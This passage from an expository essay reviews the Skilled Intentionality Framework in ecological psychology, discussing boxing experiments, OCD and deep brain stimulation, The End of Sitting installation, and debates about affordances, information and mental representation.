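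The main example in these papers comes from boxing. In one of the experiments behind it, reported in *How Boxers Decide to Punch a Target*, Hristovski, Davids and colleagues (2006) asked eight novices who had just finished a two-semester course to punch a heavy bag fixed to a wall. Each boxer threw 60 punches from each of a series of marks 10 centimetres apart and was told to make them effective and varied. The researchers measured the distance to the bag in lengths of the boxer's arm. Nobody punched from beyond about 1.2 arm lengths. Jabs appeared at around 1.2 and hooks at around 0.9, followed by right uppercuts at 0.8 and left uppercuts at 0.65. Jabs disappeared below 0.45, and when the boxers leaned against the bag they threw only hooks.

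The mixture of punches was most unpredictable at about 0.6 arm lengths, or 42 centimetres for a boxer with a 70-centimetre arm. There, boxers used all six types of punch with fairly similar frequency. Hristovski and colleagues concluded that boxers at this distance are in a metastable state, from which they can easily switch between punches.

Bruineberg and Rietveld went further and claimed that the zone around 0.6 will draw an expert boxer in, because it offers so many options. The experiment gives this little support, because the boxers were novices and stood where the experimenters told them to, so their behaviour couldn't show where they preferred to be. Hristovski and colleagues thought instead that in a match this distance drives boxers apart, since the opponent has just as many options there. They said, from informal observation of matches, that boxers spend much of their time at the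 edge of jabbing range, and that when one attacks, the two usually end up back at that distance or in a clinch.

It is also doubtful that the punch frequencies show metastability. The boxers were told to vary their punches, and boxers who do so will vary them most at the distances where the most punches work. A boxer with six perfectly stable punches who picked among them more or less at random would produce the same frequencies. The experiment does establish that the punches people select depend closely on distance relative to their arm length.

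Better evidence would come from following one person over time. *Metastable attunement and real-life skilled behavior* (Bruineberg, Seifert and colleagues, 2021), which Rietveld and Kiverstein co-authored, describes a football player's progress over twelve training sessions in a study by Chow and colleagues. The player began with one pattern of movement, went back and forth among several in the early sessions, and kept to a single pattern from the seventh session on. This looks more like a system that visits patterns and leaves them, but it concerns one person learning a skill, and Bruineberg and Rietveld's theory was about people who are already skilled.

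Bruineberg and colleagues also report a study of expert ice climbers, who sometimes cross their ice tools in a way that does not help their balance. When the climbers watched videos of themselves, they explained that they were feeling for existing holes in the ice. If they found a good one, they could hook the blade into it, and otherwise they could swing the tool. The interviews revealed a concern that researchers could not have identified from the recorded movements alone, which partly answers the worry about circular explanations.

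### When the wrong things solicit

Obsessive-compulsive disorder is a hard case for any theory in which solicitations depend on a person's concerns. People with the disorder may wash their hands for hours even though they know it is pointless and wish they could stop. About one patient in ten gets no benefit from drugs or therapy. Some of these patients have received deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send continuous pulses to a chosen area of the brain.

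de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2013), in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, drew on interviews with 14 such patients, seven women and seven men aged 25 to 67. All had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, and all had also had cognitive behavioural therapy. De Haan asked them open questions about what had changed. Some patients had improved only slightly on the standard scale of symptoms but described a difference of day and night. One had gone from gloom to thriving within two minutes of the current coming on, and now thought "oh but I *can* do this". Another spoke of having lived "in a cocoon of compulsions".

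To make sense of these reports, de Haan and colleagues gave the field of relevant affordances three dimensions. Its *width* is the range of things a person feels able to do, its *depth* is how far ahead the person looks, and its *height* is how strongly each affordance solicits. On this model, the field is flat in depression, because nothing attracts the person more than anything else. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, it has shrunk to one very strong solicitation that the person has to deal with now. After successful stimulation, the patients took an interest in more things and made plans again. They cared less about dirty dishes and more about friends. They did not regard these interests as new. Some had always wanted to go riding or play in a band, but the disorder had made this unthinkable.

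For years, the patients acted against their long-standing wishes, which are evidence about their concerns that is independent of their behavior. So a person's strongest solicitations need not reflect what the person cares about. De Haan and colleagues explain this mismatch as a disturbance of the tendency towards an optimal grip. Patients feel a tension that ordinary action fails to relieve, and repeat the action "*until it feels right*". They try to regain control by attending closely to every movement, but this makes the movements feel strange, which increases the tension. The explanation is plausible, and it means that the framework needs to treat concerns and felt tension as separate factors, since tension can lead a person to act against their concerns.

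The interviews are limited evidence for the theory. The researchers developed the three dimensions from the patients' accounts and from concepts they already had from phenomenology and ecological psychology, so the same interviews could not test those dimensions. They also did not measure the dimensions, which appear only in a sketch. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) extended the interviews to 18 patients, again to map the variety of changes.

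A later study by another group, *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, drew on interviews with patients who had responded to the treatment and with their carers. It found much the same changes in mood, openness and spontaneity, but explained recovery with a model of cognitive appraisal, meaning how patients assess their thoughts and situation, so the reports fit more than one theory. Bruineberg and Rietveld hoped to do better with a model of the brain that would yield testable predictions about the disorder and its treatment, and in 2014 they were still working on it.

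### Architects at work and an office without chairs

Rietveld also applied the framework to architecture. He and Brouwers carried out an ethnography of architects, closely observing how they design. Bruineberg and colleagues cite its finding that architects keep "switching between different ways of visualising the design", which stops the design from getting stuck. They interpret this as skilled people moving towards a better grip on many affordances together, including those of a building that doesn't exist yet. This interpretation applies the theory but doesn't test it, because an observer who already thinks of design as a search for grip will easily see a change of sketch or model as part of that search.

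The End of Sitting is a more literal application. Rietveld's studio RAAAF and the artist Barbara Visser built it in Amsterdam in 2014, after the Dutch government had asked for a vision of the office of 2025. In *Situating the Embodied Mind in a Landscape of Standing Affordances*, Rietveld recalls that the ministry's own plans all began from desks and chairs, despite growing evidence that long sitting is unhealthy. The installation had no desks or chairs and was a large sculpture of sloping surfaces on which people could work standing, leaning or lying down. The designers made it comfortable, but not enough for people to stay in one posture for long.

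Withagen and Caljouw (2015) compared working in The End of Sitting with working in an ordinary office. Eighteen students and recent graduates spent 75 minutes in each, preparing a short talk on a chapter of philosophy. Half started in each office. In the ordinary office everyone sat the whole time, except for one person who walked about reading for just under two minutes. In The End of Sitting, 15 of the 18 worked in more than one posture and more than one spot. Taller people tended to choose higher surfaces to stand at (correlation 0.69). Participants reported more energy and more tired legs after The End of Sitting than after the ordinary office, but no difference in concentration.

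The researchers had told the participants not to sit on top of the sculpture, which was flat enough to sit on, so the absence of sitting was partly due to that instruction. They also noted that the novelty might wear off, or that people might have been looking for one good posture and would have stayed in it once they found it. A later study, *RAAAF's office landscape The End of Sitting* (Caljouw, de Vries and Withagen, 2017), measured the energy use and comfort of 24 people, but it assigned them to each workspace for ten minutes, so it couldn't show what the surfaces invite people to do.

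The 2015 experiment tested the design, since people might have stayed put, but it hardly tested the theory. Anyone would predict that people move around when their legs get tired, and the match between surface and people's height resembles what ecological psychologists had long found for stairs. To test the account of selection, researchers would have to predict which surfaces will attract people with different concerns or skills, then vary those concerns or skills while keeping the surfaces the same.

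In 2012 Rob Withagen, a movement scientist at the University of Groningen, and his colleagues argued that affordances can invite behaviour as well as make it possible. Researchers knew a good deal about how affordances depend on the body, but an architect couldn't use that knowledge to explain why people take one staircase and ignore another that they could climb just as easily. Whether an affordance exists and whether it invites behaviour therefore need separate explanations. Rietveld and Kiverstein agree and cite him.

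In Bruineberg and Rietveld's terminology, a solicitation is an affordance that stands out as relevant, so whatever solicits an action must also afford it. Withagen, who has since written of a "field of invitations", separates invitations from affordances more sharply. If the two are separate, something can invite an action that it doesn't afford, as Gibson's glass door does. Such cases are awkward for the framework, because the person feels a pull and gets ready to act although there is no affordance to respond to. Withagen and his colleagues also give the agent a more active part, describing agency as the capacity to vary how strongly one is coupled to one's surroundings. A person can therefore, to some extent, resist an invitation or give in to it. In Bruineberg and Rietveld's account, the interaction among the person's states of readiness determines which of these happens.

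## Can such affordances be perceived, and do they explain thought without representations?

Rietveld and Kiverstein extend affordances from movement to judgement. In their view, a nettle leaf affords being correctly judged to be a nettle, because people have a practice of naming plants and the skills to take part in it. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, point out that the difference between a nettle leaf and a mint leaf can matter to someone making tea. A traveller who doesn't use a red pen because the customs form requires blue ink is responding to what the pens afford, just as a climber responds to the height of a step.

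Psychologists usually class judging, planning and imagining as "higher" cognition, and many assume that these need mental representations even if grasping a cup does not. Rietveld and Kiverstein argue that people who judge or plan are using more of their skills on more of the same landscape of affordances. Andrew Wilson doubts that anyone can perceive such affordances. Many cognitive scientists also doubt that skill could replace representations when people think about absent things.

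### Wilson's challenge

Gibson held that the central question about affordances was whether light carries information about them, rather than whether they exist. In 2016 Wilson, who defends Turvey's view that affordances are dispositions, put this question to Rietveld and Kiverstein. He granted that one can define relations between a form of life and its surroundings, but he knew of no evidence that such a relation structures light, sound or anything else that reaches the senses. If it doesn't, Wilson argued, it cannot guide movement, and we should not call it an affordance.

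Wilson's own account avoids the problem. The relation between a rock's size and weight matters to someone who wants to throw it, while its colour hardly does. Both are properties of a physical object, so they can affect the light it reflects or how it feels in the hand, and the thrower can detect these effects. Wilson therefore asked Rietveld and Kiverstein for an example of an affordance that fits their definition but not his, and that produces information. Experimenters could then test whether people act as if they perceive it, and alter the information to find out how they do so.

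Wilson was responding to answers in which Rietveld and Kiverstein said that affordances do not need information that lawfully specifies them. They held that the concept covers everything people can skilfully engage with, and that perceiving an affordance means being ready to act on one that matters. They also criticised Wilson for starting from a task, such as steering around a pole with a stop sign on it. Someone in a tank would not care about the pole, and Rietveld and Kiverstein think a theory should explain why a person cares about one task and not another.

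That is a fair complaint about research on tasks, but it doesn't meet Wilson's challenge, because someone who cares about the pole still has to detect it. The challenge is a hard one. If the postal service stops emptying a postbox but leaves it standing, the box reflects the same light as before but no longer affords posting a letter, so the light cannot specify that affordance.

### The can and the beer

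Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for 'higher' cognition*, accept that physical laws do not tie most social affordances to patterns in light. They call information that specifies its source, the kind Turvey and his colleagues had in mind, *lawful ecological information*. *General ecological information* is any regularity in an animal's surroundings in which one thing makes another likely. For example, a pub makes beer likely, and a shadow of a certain shape makes a bird of prey likely, although sometimes a toy kite casts it. Lawful information is the special case in which the first thing determines the second.

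Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is an unopened beer can on a table in a bright room. The light from the can specifies the can by the laws of optics, and beer cans contain beer by custom. Together, these mean that the light carries information about the beer, even though the beer reflects no light to anyone in the room. If someone at the brewery had filled the can with water by mistake, the light would still specify a can, but the custom would have failed, and a person who said that the can contained beer would be wrong. They attribute the error to the person's use of the information, since light cannot be right or wrong.

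They extend this reasoning to things much further away. Someone who lives beside the last stop of tram 3 in Amsterdam can tell from the kitchen clock, even with the curtains drawn, that it is time to leave, because the clock matches the driver's and the driver normally leaves on time. Any such link can fail. If there were four, and each held 95% of the time independently of the others, all four would hold together about 81% of the time. The resident would sometimes miss the tram, but much less often than someone who ignored the clock.

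The can seems to be the kind of case Wilson asked for, since people act on something that no law of optics specifies, and researchers could test it experimentally. They might train two groups with different customs, so that identical cans held beer for one group and paint for the other. Each group would presumably learn to treat the cans accordingly. But Wilson could say that both groups perceive a can and have learned different things about cans, so the experiment would not show that anyone perceives the beer. A cognitive psychologist would call the can a cue from which the drinker infers the beer, which is the view of perception Gibson set out to replace.

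Bruineberg and colleagues openly broaden the meaning of "information", and they say that every such chain has to begin with a lawful link, such as the light from the hands of the clock. So they have not met Wilson's demand in his sense of the word, though they are right that people rely all day on regularities that have exceptions. Their best argument that relying on them can count as perceiving is the example of a vet who sees from an X-ray that a dog's leg is broken, without knowing how X-rays work. That description seems natural, but the example supports perception through instruments better than perception through customs, because physics ties the X-ray image to the bone far more tightly than custom ties a fridge to beer.

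The broader definition also makes it harder to say what a person perceives. Withagen and van der Kamp pointed out in 2010 that if one pattern goes with several things, the pattern alone cannot determine which of them someone perceives. A fridge, for example, makes both milk and beer likely. They proposed defining information relative to the animal that uses it. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, come close to this, holding that light contains information about affordances only in relation to what animals in a form of life can do with it. Bruineberg and colleagues instead keep information independent of its users and say that a person's selective openness determines which of the possible things they perceive. That is consistent, but it makes their account of perception depend heavily on their account of selection.

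### Remembering a house in New Jersey

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described a class of "representation-hungry" problems, which seem impossible to solve without representations. Some involve things that are absent, merely possible or non-existent. Others involve properties too abstract for the senses to detect, such as belonging to the Pope. In their reply, Kiverstein and Rietveld take a representation to be a stand-in for something absent, and one that can be inaccurate, as when someone remembers green walls as blue.

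Rietveld and Kiverstein discuss a person who uses a watch to catch the 17.30 train home for dinner. Looking at the watch, locking the office and walking to the station are all parts of getting home, and at each step the person responds to something present. They argue that the person's thinking is therefore never cut off from the surroundings, as it would be if it consisted of operations on inner symbols.

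This works when something nearby is regularly connected with the absent thing, but memory is often harder to explain this way. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro describes imagining the New Jersey house where he grew up in the 1970s, including the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. He may not have thought about these things for decades, and none of them is in front of him. Kiverstein and Rietveld suggest that he re-enacts seeing the house by getting into the states of readiness he would be in if he were there, without making the movements. They quote Gibson's remark that a perceptual system can also operate "without the constraint of the stimulus flux". Since they think that seeing involves no representations, they conclude that re-enacting it involves none either.

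That does not follow. When Shapiro looked at the poster as a boy, it guided his looking, and a second glance would have corrected any mistake about where it was. Now he can't look again, yet he can still say where the bathroom was and be right or wrong about it. To the objection that he needs an inner model of the house, Kiverstein and Rietveld reply that what matters is how his patterns of readiness match affordances in the landscape, not how a model in his head matches the world. But his patterns of readiness are states of him, he uses them to describe a house that is absent, and they may match it badly. By Kiverstein and Rietveld's own definition, these patterns sound like representations.

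Kiverstein and Rietveld's best defence is that Shapiro is performing an activity rather than consulting a representation. A tennis player who practises a serve without a ball does not seem to be representing a serve. But if she does it to find out which foot she normally puts forward, she is using one movement to learn about another, and it may mislead her. Shapiro does something similar when he re-enacts seeing the house to describe it. Kiverstein and Rietveld make it plausible that a stand-in need not be a picture or a sentence in the head, but they do not show that there is no stand-in.

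Rietveld and Kiverstein acknowledge that their account is incomplete, and they say little about abstract thought. They suggest that children learn, by talking with adults, to group things that look nothing alike. This is a promising way to explain how people group the Pope's belongings, because ownership is a practice, and anyone who wants to know what the Pope owns can ask or look at an inventory.

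### Deciding to catch the tram

Brancazio and Segundo Ortin (2020), in *Distal engagement*, also reject representations, but they think that accounts like the one of the tram begin too late. The kitchen clock shows everyone in the apartment the same time, but it prompts only the person who already means to catch the tram. The regularities explain how that person carries out the plan, but not how they came to have it. Interests and preferences don't explain that either. Two people may like restaurants equally, and one of them may turn down an invitation because they decided last year to save for a house.

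Brancazio and Segundo Ortin borrow the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's distinction between distal, proximal and motor intentions, which Borowiecki (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Organism-Dependent Affordances*, illustrates with a climber. The climber first forms a distal intention to climb El Capitan next summer. At the foot of the rock, the climber forms a proximal intention to take a particular route, and during the climb motor intentions adjust the grip of the fingers. Brancazio and Segundo Ortin think that the Skilled Intentionality Framework can explain how one proximal intention leads to the next, but that it leaves out the distal intention that connects them.

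Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin's remedy is language that people direct at themselves. We learn to influence other people with words, then use the same skill on ourselves. Someone crossing town for a burrito may mutter that the errands come first, and then start noticing shops instead. In their view, the muttering is a way of regulating one's own behaviour, and the intention is part of this continuing regulation, not a separate mental item that guides it. Segundo-Ortin and Kalis (2022), in *Intentions in Ecological Psychology*, instead use the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's work to explain what intentions are if they are not representations.

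Self-directed speech probably explains a good deal of planning, but people also keep to plans for hours without saying anything about them. Someone who promised at breakfast to be home for dinner may not think of it again until five o'clock, and then get up and leave. Sometimes a calendar or a colleague reminds them, but often nothing does. Something in the person lasted through the afternoon and was connected to dinner rather than to some other appointment. If the dinner was on Thursday, it also led the person to leave on the wrong day.

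### Imagining an unfinished building

Rietveld and his co-workers have studied imagination by observing architects. One team had watched people lean and stand in the Amsterdam installation of The End of Sitting before designing a version for Chicago. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the architects learned about Chicago from this, because people lean in much the same way in both cities, though people in Chicago are on average a bit shorter and bigger. A scale model in the studio connected the architects to the future visitors, much as a fridge connects a thirsty person to the beer inside.

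But a scale model is itself a representation, which designers build to stand in for something absent. The example shows that people can imagine using representations outside the head, and few cognitive scientists would deny that. General ecological information also helps little when the imagined thing never exists, since nothing in our surroundings makes an invented planet likely. Bruineberg and colleagues suggest that science-fiction writers are skilled at varying familiar constraints, but leave the details to future research.

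*Situated imagination* (van Dijk and Rietveld, 2020) relies less on regularities. Van Dijk and Rietveld watched architects make an art installation, and distinguished small-scale affordances, such as picking up a phone, from the large-scale affordance of making the installation, which unfolded over months. Stankozi's *Imagination, ecologized and enacted* recounts an episode in which the project leader used a phone to show the others a photograph of an old model and told them to imagine a newly installed cable "here". They compared the picture with their own position until the two corresponded. Van Dijk and Rietveld argue that people can experience such activity as imaginative because several affordances are unfolding at once and are not yet determinate.

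Stankozi objects that this covers only some imagining. A person facing slippery stepping stones may imagine crossing them without being involved in any long project. Stankozi attributes this imagining to the person becoming aware that the possibilities of stepping and slipping compete. Earlier slips have left traces in the nervous system, such as strengthened connections between neurons, that affect how strongly the person hesitates. Stankozi thinks these traces can serve as representations once the person becomes aware of them, so a theory that starts from affordances may still end up with representations.

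Koutamanis (2025), in *The Case for Design Affordances*, doubts that large-scale affordances explain how designers work. Chairs afford sitting to nearly everyone, but designers who start from the same brief produce very different buildings. The idea that seems to have guided a project may be a justification the designers made up afterwards. Saying that a roof affords a dormer window also leaves out most of the work, since somebody has to work out where the stairs will go, whether the roof is strong enough, and what the law and the budget allow. Van Dijk and Rietveld can agree that much remains to be settled, because they hold that people make affordances determinate by acting on them. But if the affordance becomes determinate only as the work proceeds, it cannot fully explain why the work took the direction it did.

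A representationalist can answer these arguments without defending elaborate inner models. They only need to claim that experience leaves people with states that are connected to particular absent things, that people use these states in dealing with those things, and that the states can be wrong. Kiverstein and Rietveld could reply that such states exist but aren't representations, because they prepare a person to act and don't describe anything. Experiments may not settle this disagreement. Borowiecki reviews evidence that practice changes the brain and makes movements faster and less variable, and concludes that both sides can account for it.

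### Hutto and Satne on content

Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne also think that minds can work without representations, but Kiverstein and Rietveld reject their distinction between basic minds and minds with content. Hutto and Satne hold that basic minds have no content, meaning nothing that could be true or false, and that content begins with social practices such as making true statements. As Kiverstein and Rietveld describe the view, a frog that snaps at flies has only "ur-intentionality", an evolved or learned tendency to respond to certain targets. The frog makes no false claim when it snaps at some other small dark object. Humans also have a second kind of intentionality, which involves content.

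Kiverstein and Rietveld think this makes animals too simple, since thermostats and missile guidance systems respond to targets too. A rabbit nibbling a carrot is also ready to run for its hole, and a rustle in the bushes is enough to make the hole matter more than the carrot. They therefore replace ur-intentionality with skilled intentionality, and count stating a fact as one more skill. They suspect that Hutto and Satne will have to explain how content gets from social practices into individual heads, and will end up positing the inner representations they wanted to avoid.

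The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Kiverstein and Rietveld call it "undeniable that people do engage in representational styles of thinking", and they describe maps, diagrams and sentences as systems of representation. They deny only that the skill of using these rests on representations in the head. Both sides can therefore accept that someone who calls a leaf a nettle says something true or false, and that doing so requires a shared practice. They disagree about whether making such claims is a new kind of intentionality or a new use of an existing kind.

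Both also have to explain truth. The philosopher John Haugeland argued that a community cannot be wrong about what its own rules count as proper, but can be wrong about the facts. Nineteenth-century astronomers, for example, could competently discuss the planet that Urbain Le Verrier had proposed between Mercury and the Sun, but there was no such planet. Kiverstein and Rietveld reply that practices of speaking are material as well as social, so people can discover from the world that they are mistaken. They add that language lets us name things that do not exist, as when friends talk about Christian's brother although Christian has none. This describes what people can do, but doesn't explain what makes their words about a planet or a brother. The tendency towards an optimal grip doesn't seem to explain it either, because that tendency reduces felt tension, and a person can be at ease with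 a false belief.
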